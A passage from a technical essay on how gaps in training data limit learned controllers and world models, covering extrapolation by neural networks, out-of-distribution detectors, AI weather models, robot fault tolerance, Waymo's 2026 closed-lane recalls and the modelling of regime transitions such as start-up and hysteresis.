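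Van Waarde and colleagues give a similar example with an unstable plant that has two state variables. Two recorded steps are not enough to identify the plant, but they are enough to determine a single gain that is guaranteed to stabilise it. More demanding design goals require more informative data. Designing a linear quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of deviations and control effort, generally requires data that identify the plant.

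The data can also be sufficient to identify the pump's effect but not the plant's own behavior. Suppose the coolant is exactly at the set point, the pump runs one unit faster for one step, and the temperature drops by 0.5 degrees. This determines b, but a could be anything. Each possible plant has some gain that would stabilise it, but no single gain stabilises them all, so these data are not enough to choose a controller that is guaranteed to work.

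*The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) describes this kind of design as robust control, which means designing for a whole set of plants at once, with the data determining the set. If the model includes the pump-trip indicator but the log has no trips, the set contains plants with every possible c, including plants in which a trip adds a thousand degrees per step. No design can be guaranteed for all of them. Omitting the indicator is arguably worse, because the set then leaves out the real plant after a trip, and a guarantee for every plant in the set does not cover it.

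The 2019 results assume a linear plant and noise-free data. Noise enlarges the set of plants consistent with the data, which makes guarantees harder to obtain.

### Plenty of states, too few actions

The same problem occurs in neural networks that learn from camera images. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the control input. A robot can use such a model to compare possible actions before taking one.

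The first test used a simulated vehicle that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and has to steer around a disc. The training data came from expert and random steering, with every collision left out. The data were densest near the disc but showed little variety in steering there, because only a few steering choices avoid a collision at that distance. A count of recorded positions would have missed this gap and made coverage near the disc look excellent.

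As a result, the model underestimated the effect of steering near the obstacle. In the simulator's equations, a given change in steering rate turns the vehicle by the same amount everywhere. The model's predictions changed too little, even for small changes in steering, and the shortfall grew with larger ones, so the model could predict almost the same state for a safe action and a dangerous one.

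This also misled the out-of-distribution detectors, which are supposed to flag inputs unlike the training data. Yu and colleagues tried three, each with a threshold calibrated to accept about 90% of normal samples:

- A nearest-neighbour detector measured the distance from the predicted state to predictions for the training data. As the steering moved further from what the drivers had done, its average score never reached the threshold.
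- An ensemble measured disagreement between ten predictors trained to copy the model. Because they shared its bias, their disagreement sometimes fell as the steering became more unusual.
- A flow-matching detector, which learns to transform predicted states into a standard bell-shaped distribution and flags those that land far out, responded best. It still accepted some dangerous actions.

The cooling loop has a simple version of this failure. At 1 degree above the set point, the recorded action is u = 1.2, and the wrong model correctly predicts that the loop will go to 0.5 degrees. With u = 0, the true loop goes to 1.1, but the wrong model predicts 0.8. A detector that checks only whether the predicted temperature is similar to those in the log would accept 0.8, because the log contains many temperatures between 0 and 1.

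Yu and colleagues prove conditions under which a detector must accept actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly. They consider actions at increasing distances from a recorded action that the detector accepts with some margin. They assume that, per unit of distance, the true outcome changes by at least a certain amount and the model's prediction by at most a smaller amount, and that the detector's score cannot change much faster than the prediction. The prediction error then grows with distance, while the score stays low. If the margin is large enough, there is a range of distances at which the detector accepts every available action even though the error exceeds a chosen level.

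For example, suppose that for each unit of distance from the recorded action, the true outcome changes by at least 1 and the prediction by at most 0.2. Suppose also that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the prediction, the margin is 0.3, and the error at the recorded action is 0.1. The error is then certain to exceed 0.5 for any action more than (0.5 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75 units away, and the detector is certain to accept any action up to 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 units away. Every available action between those distances is therefore badly predicted and accepted, provided the assumed rates hold that far out. The proposition is about prediction errors, which may or may not lead to a collision.

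Yu and colleagues' remedy needs no examples of collisions. It adds a penalty during training when the model's predictions respond less than a chosen amount to changes in the control input. They apply the penalty only to the training samples with the most similar neighbours (the top 30% in the first test), because forcing a strong response where data are sparse can magnify errors.

The detectors then served as safety filters, replacing any action proposed by a controller that looked out-of-distribution. In the first two tasks below, the controller chose actions at random. These tasks used the simulated vehicle and a four-legged robot that learned from 60 minutes of collision-free remote driving.

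| Task and detector | Safe runs, ordinary model | Safe runs, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated vehicle, flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated vehicle, ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot, ensemble | 15% | 75% |

Each entry for the simulated vehicle is based on 200 runs. Yu and colleagues report 50 runs per entry for the real robot, but the ensemble results of 15% and 75% don't correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 50, so either those results or the number of runs is probably wrong. Even 50 safe runs out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, by the rule of three.

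In a third task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. With a mediocre controller, the arm failed in 24.3% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 19.6% with a filter based on the ordinary model, and 15.0% with the penalty. With controllers trained inside the learned models, failures fell from 11.8% with the ordinary model to 4.7% with the penalty, but unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. A more permissive threshold gave 8.5% failures and 0.7% unfinished runs, both lower than with the ordinary model.

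The improvement depends on tuning. Applying the penalty to all the training data made the simulated vehicle less safe than applying it selectively, though still safer than with no penalty. Requiring too strong a response in the block task raised failures to 12.8%, above the ordinary model's rate. Training the model to work out the recorded action from the states before and after it produced fewer safe runs than using the penalty with all three detectors. The penalty also lengthened training for the simulated vehicle from 23.1 to 27.6 hours.

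These are good results for a simple change, but the penalty only adds an assumption that steering matters. It adds no information about what steering does, including the direction of its effect. For the simulated vehicle, the model's error on ordinary next-step predictions fell only from 0.0629 to 0.0614, so the better safety probably came mostly from detecting unfamiliar actions. Yu and colleagues do not claim accurate predictions under arbitrary new conditions, and their method does not address changes in the camera images.

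### What common models predict outside their data

If the data do not determine the answer in a new condition, the prediction depends on the model's mathematical form. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs zero below some point and a straight line above it. Together they produce a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost piece continues beyond the last training point.

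Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to these predictions explained more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network's predictions approach a straight line in any direction from the origin, under idealised assumptions, including infinite width.

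In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured how three kinds of network extrapolate x² after training on values between −3 and 3. In a cooling loop, x² could stand for the pressure lost to friction, which grows roughly with the square of the flow rate in turbulent flow. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly.

The ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge. A line with that slope gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth unit common in large language models. It followed the curve best up to x = 6, but much farther out its output also became a straight line. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

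Networks with complex inputs such as images may behave differently. Rocha and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which, as the inputs became more unusual, predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the whole training set. They consider this more dangerous in some respects, because an average-looking answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

Gaps inside the data can cause the same errors. If a network draws a straight line across a gap of width h in the function x², the largest error is h²/4. Suppose the log contains flows of 0.5 under natural circulation and 3 with the pump running, but nothing in between. Halfway across the gap, the line gives 4.6, while the true value is 3.1. This is an easy case because it assumes that friction follows the same formula throughout.

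Gaussian processes, another common choice, predict by comparing a new input with the recorded ones and giving similar records more weight. In their most common form, far from all the data, the prediction returns to a default value that the engineer chose beforehand, often zero, and the model's uncertainty estimate rises to a preset maximum. How well this uncertainty warns of missing conditions depends on a setting for each input, called the length scale, that determines how far apart two values must be to count as different.

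If the pump-trip indicator is always 0 in the log, the data cannot determine its length scale, for the same reason they could not determine c. Suppose the log covers normal operation densely and without noise. Length scales of 1 and 10 fit the log equally well, but they give different results for a trip. With a length scale of 1, the model's variance for a trip is 63% of its maximum. With a length scale of 10, it is 1%, and the prediction is almost identical to the one for a running pump.

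Networks sometimes extrapolate correctly, and Rocha and colleagues identify two conditions for this. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must distinguish that function from the others the network could represent. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can learn the absolute value of x and extend it with almost no error, because the function is two straight lines. The network could also represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven. These conditions correspond closely to the two ways of lacking a parameter.

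A flexible model also needs more varied data than a simple one. Xu and colleagues point out that a linear model can recover a linear function if no input is a fixed combination of the others. A ReLU network learning the same function may need training data in every direction around the origin, because it has many more ways to fit the training data. Replacing a simple model of the cooling loop with a large network may therefore make the missing conditions harder to infer, even if the network predicts normal operation better.

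### When normal data can be enough

Known physics can help a model predict conditions that were never recorded. If engineers know that friction grows with the square of the flow, they can find the constant from a single accurate measurement and correctly predict the friction at double the recorded flow. They could also predict natural circulation without having recorded a trip. Density differences drive the flow and friction resists it, so the flow settles where the two balance. Engineers know the height of the loop and the density of the coolant, and they can work out the friction from normal operation.

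This works if the equation still holds in the new condition and every constant in it is known or can be measured beforehand. Both assumptions can fail here. At very low flow, friction may become proportional to the flow rather than to its square. A stopped pump also obstructs the coolant, and engineers can't determine by how much from records of a running pump, so they would need the manufacturer's figures or a separate test.

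Ullrich and colleagues distinguish relationships that stay the same beyond the training data, such as those produced by a physical mechanism, from those that hold only under the recorded conditions. The dependence of coolant density on temperature stays the same beyond the data. In the log, the pump also runs faster when the coolant is warm, but the controller causes this, and the relationship ends when the controller is switched off.

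Building known structure into a network can help for the same reason. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated better when their designers included the right nonlinear operations. Rocha and colleagues add that this works only when the designer supplies the correct structure, so the designer must already know it.

Shared dynamics can also make new conditions predictable. For the frozen pump, a model with the correct a and b predicts the rise to 2.59 degrees exactly, even if that failure has never occurred, because the fault changes the pump's commands but not how the coolant responds. The same holds for many sensor faults. Engineers who excite the loop properly during normal operation can work out the consequences of such failures without waiting for one.

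Extreme values can be covered in the same way. In a linear plant, a disturbance ten times as large produces a response ten times as large. If warm river water adds 0.5 degrees at every step, the excess settles at 1 degree under the usual controller, and doubling the addition to 1 degree doubles the excess to 2 degrees. This extrapolation requires that a and b are known, that they stay the same at the higher temperature, and that the pump does not reach its maximum speed.

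Finally, a controller may tolerate changes that nobody has measured. With a = 1.1 and K = 1.2, the cooling loop remains stable for any b between 0.083 and 1.75, so the pump could lose five-sixths of its effect before the excess began to grow. Such a margin helps only if engineers have reason to believe that the change will stay within it. A complete pump trip reduces b to zero, which is outside the stable range.

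Stability can also be too weak a requirement. If b fell to 0.1, the loop would still be stable, but with river water adding 0.5 degrees per step, the excess would climb towards 25 degrees. The protection system would shut off the heat source at 15 degrees.

Outside knowledge and margins are most useful when combined with data. The log from the single controller guaranteed only K = 1.2. If the pump's data sheet establishes that b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the same log guarantees every gain between about 0.37 and 3.7. But engineers can be badly misled if they calculate a margin from a model that merely fits the log. In the wrong model, with a = 0.8, the coolant returns to its set point even when b is zero, so the calculation would wrongly show that the loop is safe even if the pump has no effect.

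## What happens when learned systems meet conditions that training left out?

Data from normal operation often do not determine what a model will predict in new conditions, and engineers cannot work out from theory alone how large the errors will be in a particular system. To find out, researchers can remove a condition from the training data, or vary one that training held fixed, and measure the result. Incidents in service are harder to interpret, because the public rarely learns what the training data contained.

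### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a removal experiment on FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather. A gray swan is a physically possible extreme so rare that the training data contain no example of it. Like a model of the cooling loop, FourCastNet predicts the next state from the current one. But it only forecasts, so its errors cannot make the weather worse in the way that a controller's errors can overheat a plant.

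Researchers trained several versions of the network on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the three highest of the five wind-speed categories. For two more versions, they removed these storms from only one region, the North Atlantic for one and the western Pacific for the other. They tested every version on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

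All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, even though its data included many weaker ones. An engineer comparing only overall scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did better. They had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from storms of similar strength elsewhere.

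Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a second 2025 paper, on the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm's rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for the region, but GraphCast, another AI weather model, still forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers credit this to similar storms from other regions in the training data, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

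Newer models do well on cyclones when their training data include cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of the models can be run operationally by weather agencies, and both improved on a leading physics-based forecast by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is consistent with the 2025 experiment, because nobody had removed the strong storms from these models' training data.

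### A stunt-driving controller outside its training conditions

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) varied conditions that training had held fixed. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and carries on in the same direction, now facing forwards. Researchers study such maneuvers because a rapid turn can sometimes avoid a crash that braking cannot.

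The G-Maneuver controller follows a five-phase schedule. It accelerates in reverse, steers, counter-steers, accelerates forwards and brakes. The commands within each phase are fixed, and the controller moves to the next phase when a measurement, such as the reverse speed or the angle turned, reaches a threshold. Arab and the other developers had AI language models revise the schedule after each simulated trial. They used only dry asphalt and one starting condition, and reported success in 90.11% of trials.

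For the validation, the researchers ran 1,152 trials in a driving simulator, one for each combination of six settings. They accepted a trial if the car came within 10 degrees of a 180-degree turn while the controller was active and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the final half-second. The car completed the turn in 215 trials, and 195 of these, or 16.9% of all trials, also met the second requirement. In 299 trials, it turned less than 30 degrees.

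| Setting | Share of trials accepted |
|---|---|
| Wait between placing the car in the scene and starting | 0% after 0.5 seconds; 17.0% to 27.1% after longer waits |
| Weather | Clear or cloudy 20.1%; rain 22.6%; fog 4.9% |
| The controller's thresholds for reverse speed and angle turned | 0% for six of the 12 combinations; 56.2% for the best |
| Time of day | Day 16.8%; night 17.0% |
| How long the run continued after the maneuver | 16.7% to 17.2% |

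Among the physical conditions, the wait had the strongest effect. All 288 trials with a half-second wait failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. Results were far worse in fog than in rain, even though rain made the simulated road much more slippery. But in the fog trials the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the maneuver began, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the fog from that of the initial speed.

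The drop from 90.11% to 16.9% overstates the effect of new physical conditions. Two of the six settings were the controller's own thresholds, so many trials tested a controller that the researchers had deliberately mistuned. With the best of the 12 threshold combinations, 54 of 96 trials passed. The 24 of these trials with the half-second wait all failed, but that wait is partly an artefact, because a real car would not be placed on the road half a second before a stunt. Without those trials, 54 of 72 passed, or 75%.

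This calculation is biased in the controller's favor because it uses the best combination, chosen after the results were known. Still, it suggests that the weather and the starting state account for a drop of roughly 15 to 35 percentage points, rather than 73. Even the smaller drop is serious for a maneuver meant to prevent crashes.

The thresholds also interacted. Starting to counter-steer later helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second, but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6 metres per second. Engineers who varied one threshold at a time could have missed this interaction.

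The researchers also found that a loose score can reverse the conclusion. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and counted any turning after the maneuver had ended. By that score, the best combination was the highest reverse speed with the latest counter-steering, which succeeded in 54.2% of trials. By the stricter standard, every trial with that combination failed. The car typically turned only 158 degrees under control and coasted through the rest.

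Chandra Shekar and colleagues then performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper at about 6 metres per second. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance. Two slow runs are little evidence of reliability, but they helped expose a fault in the simulator, which had produced sideways forces of about 4.9 g. No tyre can produce that much force on asphalt, so the simulated failure rates at high speed may also be wrong.

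### Robots and drones with broken parts

Some learned controllers keep working after a part fails. In several recent examples, the developers had included the fault in training.

A quadcopter has two rotors that turn clockwise and two that turn anticlockwise, so their twisting forces cancel. If one rotor stops, the forces no longer balance. The usual solution is to let the drone spin and use the other three rotors to control its height and tilt. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two controllers trained to reach a desired state after losing a propeller in flight. Both reached it from various starting conditions, but only in simulation.

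*AcL: Action Learner for Fault-Tolerant Quadruped Locomotion Control* (2025) trained a separate "teacher" controller for each fault condition, then a single "student" that was rewarded for moving in the style of the teachers without copying them exactly. The student learned to walk with up to four failed joints on one or two legs. On a real four-legged robot, it walked with one or two failed joints and switched to a limping gait when the fault occurred.

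These successes show that a simulator can supply the missing experience, at least for a fault that the developers thought of and could model. They are not evidence that a controller can infer a fault from normal operation.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) is a better example of coping with a fault that training left out. OpenAI trained a controller in simulation while varying friction, object sizes and other properties over increasingly wide ranges. The researchers then tied two of the real hand's fingers together, which they had never done in training. The hand could still perform most of the moves, though less well than usual. The network had a memory of recent steps, so it could adjust to the way the hand was responding. Wide variation in training can therefore protect against some faults that nobody simulated, although tied fingers, unlike a dead motor, can still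 move.

A robot can also learn after it is damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used simulations of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a collection of thousands of ways to walk. After damage, the robot tried promising gaits, updated its estimates of how well the others would work, and usually found a good one in under two minutes. The researchers tested five kinds of damage, including missing legs, none of which had been included in training. The robot could search by trial and error because a few bad steps did little harm, which would not be true of failed attempts to control an overheating reactor.

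When a part fails, redundant hardware matters as much as training. A four-legged robot typically has 12 joints, so it has many ways to compensate for losing one, and a quadcopter that loses a rotor still has three. The cooling loop has only one pump, so it has no backup if that pump fails.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, driverless cars run by the robotaxi company Waymo repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for construction, and the company twice issued a recall. A US recall is a formal response to a safety defect and need not involve returning the vehicle. Waymo owns all the affected cars and can update their software itself.

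Waymo gave its account of the spring incidents to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). Wilkins (2026) quotes the autumn filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
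| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce the risk |
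| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 17 | California announces the restriction, and Waymo says it has stopped freeway service everywhere |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Reports of these events give conflicting dates, mainly because they refer to different steps. NHTSA (2026) lists June 12 as the date Waymo reported the first recall, while the original filing has a submission date of June 17. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's restriction took effect six days before the announcement. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the November recall on Thursday the 19th and announced it the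 next day.

Waymo withdrew only its freeway service, which had covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Keeping the cars off freeways was the interim measure. As of November 30, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

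A construction zone is foreseeable, especially when the road authority has planned it in advance and put up signs. Waymo's cars mishandled it, but this alone does not show that the training data were the cause. According to the June filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

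A lack of training examples could explain a failure to recognise a construction zone. It is a less obvious explanation for wrong priorities, which could also come from a rule engineers wrote or from how they scored the software's choices. Information about the closures may also have been a problem, since Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones.

Waymo probably had some relevant data. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025, as a spokesperson told Paoletto. They almost certainly passed construction zones in that time, though perhaps few with the same arrangement of cones.

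The repeated incidents are more revealing than any single one. By June, Waymo had at least 13 examples from its own fleet and had changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them. Eight more incidents followed in the autumn, and then three more occurred three days after another update. The autumn closures may have differed from the spring ones in some way that mattered, or the updates may not have corrected the underlying fault. Testing the updated software on closures that the developers had not used while fixing it would help to distinguish between these explanations.

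The incidents were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 events described in the June filing happening on only two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 events are not independent tests of the software and may represent just a few different closures.

The second recall filed on November 19 concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The observation differed from the state, because an officer the car cannot see may still be directing traffic. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on November 6. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations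 came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Waymo's overall record is a reported 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers, and the company says the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. This record is compatible with the recalls because an average over hundreds of millions of miles can be excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon condition badly.

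Eleven incidents without a collision are also too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If the entries were independent, the upper 95% limit on the chance of a collision per entry would be 24%. The incidents were clustered, so the evidence is weaker than that. Construction workers were in these zones, so California's regulator had good reason to act before a collision occurred.

### The San Francisco power cut

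On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company temporarily suspended its service.

Dark traffic lights are another foreseeable condition, and Waymo had prepared for them. A few days after the power cut, the company said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced a surge of these requests, and some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. This suggests that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, though a failure rate can't be calculated without a matching count of the stoppages.

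According to Waymo, the main weakness was the number of cars that needed help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours in normal service, and remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. The staff easily keep up with the 100 requests they receive each hour. Now suppose that during a power cut each car reaches six dark traffic signals an hour and asks for help at one in ten of them. The staff then receive 600 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 300 an hour until the cars stop asking or the power returns.

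Engineers would have had to test the whole fleet and its remote staff under a citywide power cut to find this problem. More recordings of single cars at dark signals would not have revealed it, because each car might have received a prompt answer from the staff. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and by revising its rules for requesting confirmation, which dated from when the fleet was smaller.

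## How should transitions between operating regimes be represented?

A controller trained on good data from two operating regimes can still handle the transition between them badly. The cooling loop's log might cover years of pumped operation, and a separate test might cover natural circulation, but neither would include the half minute when the pump coasts down. Accident records suggest that such transitions matter more than their short duration implies.

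### Accidents during start-up and shutdown

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, calls start-ups and shutdowns significantly more hazardous than normal operation. Its safety digest says that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than normal operation, and that start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events account for 50% of incidents in refining. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), a warning to US industry, cites the same digest and describes start-up as "a particularly vulnerable time".

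Both figures date from the 1990s. The first comes from a 1995 industry guideline, which took it from a 1992 report on large property losses. The second comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers. The article, citing papers from 1998, says that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has more than 50% of its incidents then. *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, a blog post by the consultancy LNS Research, traces the figure to 500 incidents collected in 1996 and notes that updated data are not readily available.

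At face value, half of the incidents in a tenth of the time means that incidents are nine times as frequent per hour during transitions as during the rest of operation. But the ExxonMobil engineers' definition of transient operations includes runaway reactions, emergency actions and even loss of containment. Counting an accident as part of a transition inflates the share of incidents attributed to transitions, so the excess risk for planned start-ups and shutdowns alone may be much smaller.

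In a narrower count, CSB (2005) found that three (8%) of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 occurred during the start-up of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Even 8% would be a high share if plants spent, say, 1% of their time starting up. The evidence that start-up is unusually dangerous is therefore fairly good, but not precise enough to support relying on a factor of five or nine.

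*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, attributes problems during start-up to inexact instructions, staff with little practice, and equipment in an unusual condition, such as a manual valve in the wrong position. It adds that many plants require manual operation during start-up. Start-up logs are therefore likely to be short, to vary between start-ups, and to show the operators' decisions rather than the automatic controller's.

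### Why transitions are hard to learn

The dynamics can change faster than a smooth model can follow. Tripathi and Raissi (2026), in *Hybrid-time PINNs*, proved this for physics-informed neural networks, which engineers train to fit measurements and obey known equations at the same time. Suppose the plant's state jumps by an amount ρ, and the network follows it to within ε in both time and state. The network then has at most 2ε of time to cover almost the whole jump, so it must change much faster than the equations allow. Its squared violation of the equations, added up over the time around the jump, is at least

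(ρ − 2ε(1 + M))² / 2ε

where M is the fastest change that the equations produce there, and ε is small enough for the bracket to be positive. Take a ball dropped from a height of 1 metre that rebounds at 80% of its impact speed. Its velocity jumps by about 8 metres per second, and M is about 11. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the minimum violation from about 155 to about 2,990, so the network can follow the bounce closely or obey the equations, but not both.

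Tripathi and Raissi also fitted a network to measurements alone, using 50 noisy readings of the ball's height during four bounces. The network matched the readings to within the noise, but in its predicted trajectory the ball reached the ground only once and sank more than 3 metres below it. Comparing the predictions with the readings would not have revealed the error.

Most plants change regime quickly rather than instantly, but even a quick change is a problem. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, simulated a 10-centimetre cube tumbling onto the ground and varied the stiffness of the contact. The cube sank 40 millimetres into the ground with the softest contact and 12 millimetres with the hardest. A harder contact changes the cube's velocity more abruptly.

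The researchers trained networks to predict the cube's motion over the next third of a second. Networks trained on 5,000 tumbles with the hardest contact predicted less accurately than networks trained on 50 tumbles with the softest. Hard contact also magnifies measurement noise, which would hurt any model. But the simulator's own equations, started from the same noisy measurements, had errors at most a tenth as large as the networks', so noise explains only a small part of the result.

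Parmar and colleagues suggest that common training methods favour the smoothest function that fits the data, which is the wrong preference at an impact. Their cube was simulated and had no controller. Even their hardest contact was close to the simulator's default setting and still far softer than that of most real objects. A controller trained with default settings may therefore face a more abrupt transition in service than any in its training.

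The plant's behavior can also depend on how it arrived at its present condition, which engineers call hysteresis. Suppose the cooling loop's heat exchanger has a fan that starts when the coolant is 10 degrees above the set point and stops when the coolant has cooled to 5 degrees above. Under a high heat load, the coolant warms by 0.4 degrees per step with the fan off and cools by 0.6 degrees per step with it on. At 7 degrees above the set point, the fan may be on or off, depending on which of the two thresholds the coolant reached last.

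As the temperature cycles between 5 and 10 degrees, the fan is off for 60% of the time. A model that receives only the temperature and minimises its squared error will predict the average change:

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

The model predicts a constant temperature, which never occurs. A temperature reading alone doesn't determine the right action either, because the pump should speed up if the coolant is warming and may slow down if it is cooling. More such readings would only make the average more precise.

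Hysteresis can also come from the physics. Tripathi and Raissi simulated a robot pulling a tightly fitted pin out of a housing. Static friction, which holds a stuck pin, is stronger than the kinetic friction on a moving one. If the pulling force is between the two, a stuck pin stays stuck but a moving pin keeps sliding.

Transitions are also brief. If the cooling loop's pump takes 30 seconds to coast down and data is logged once per second, its only trip in ten years supplies 30 of the 315 million samples.

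### What the data need to contain

A record of a transition should begin before the change and continue until the plant has settled. A model trained on isolated pairs of consecutive states can be accurate at each step but drift over the whole transition. In its example runs, *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) found such drift in models that predicted one step at a time and ignored contact. A model that first inferred whether the objects were touching could follow an object as it slipped. Engineers can check for drift by starting the model before the transition and comparing its entire predicted trajectory with the recorded one.

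The training data should include transitions between regimes in both directions. Data recorded only while a loop warms up would show that the fan starts at 10 degrees but not that it stops at 5. The transitions should also happen at several speeds. If the coolant warms over an hour, the pipes warm with it. If it warms in a minute, the pipes stay cool and absorb heat, so what happens after the coolant reaches a given temperature depends on how fast it got there.

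The samples should be dense on both sides of the boundary between regimes. The control inputs there must also vary, because a dataset can cover many states but include too few different actions.

The data should also include a mode variable, a number that identifies the current regime, such as 1 when the fan is on and 0 when it is off. With this input, the model no longer has to average the two cases. The value should be measured rather than taken from a command or schedule, since a fan can fail to start when commanded.

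An accident in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002 shows the danger of relying on the intended mode. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), steam leaking through manual valves heated chemicals left in a distillation column that had shut down five weeks earlier. Staff thought the column was isolated and on standby. The chemicals decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. A mode variable copied from the schedule would have been "standby" the whole time. The CSB advises continuing to monitor the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby.

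If nobody can measure the mode, the controller may be able to infer it from recent history. In the fan example, a rising temperature means that the fan is off. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, comparing two consecutive readings identifies the wrong mode about 24% of the time. Comparing readings four steps apart reduces this to 0.2%, because the gap between the temperature changes expected with the fan on and with it off grows from 1 degree to 4, while the noise stays the same. However, the longer comparison is slower to detect a switch, since most of the four-step window still reflects the old mode just after the fan changes. Where the fan's status can be recorded, doing so is simpler and avoids this delay.

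Finally, the data should include crossings that failed and crossings that nearly failed but recovered. Successful crossings show one way through a transition. They don't show how far the plant can stray from it, or what to do once it has. *Kairos* (2026), a technical report on a model that predicts a robot's surroundings and actions together, ranks data for future training by how much they are likely to teach about control:

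1. failures and recoveries near the boundary between success and failure
2. successes near that boundary
3. interactions with a lot of physical contact
4. ordinary successful runs
5. ordinary video of the world

The ranking assumes that a short recovery can reveal more about the margin for error than hours of routine success. This is plausible, and the ranking avoids treating every failure as equally valuable. But it is a proposal, not an experimental result. The Kairos team tested its model on benchmarks and left it to future work to show that the model reduces costly mistakes on real robots. The best order probably also depends on what data a developer already has, because a controller with no data on ordinary operation needs that before recoveries.

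### Finding a boundary with few tests

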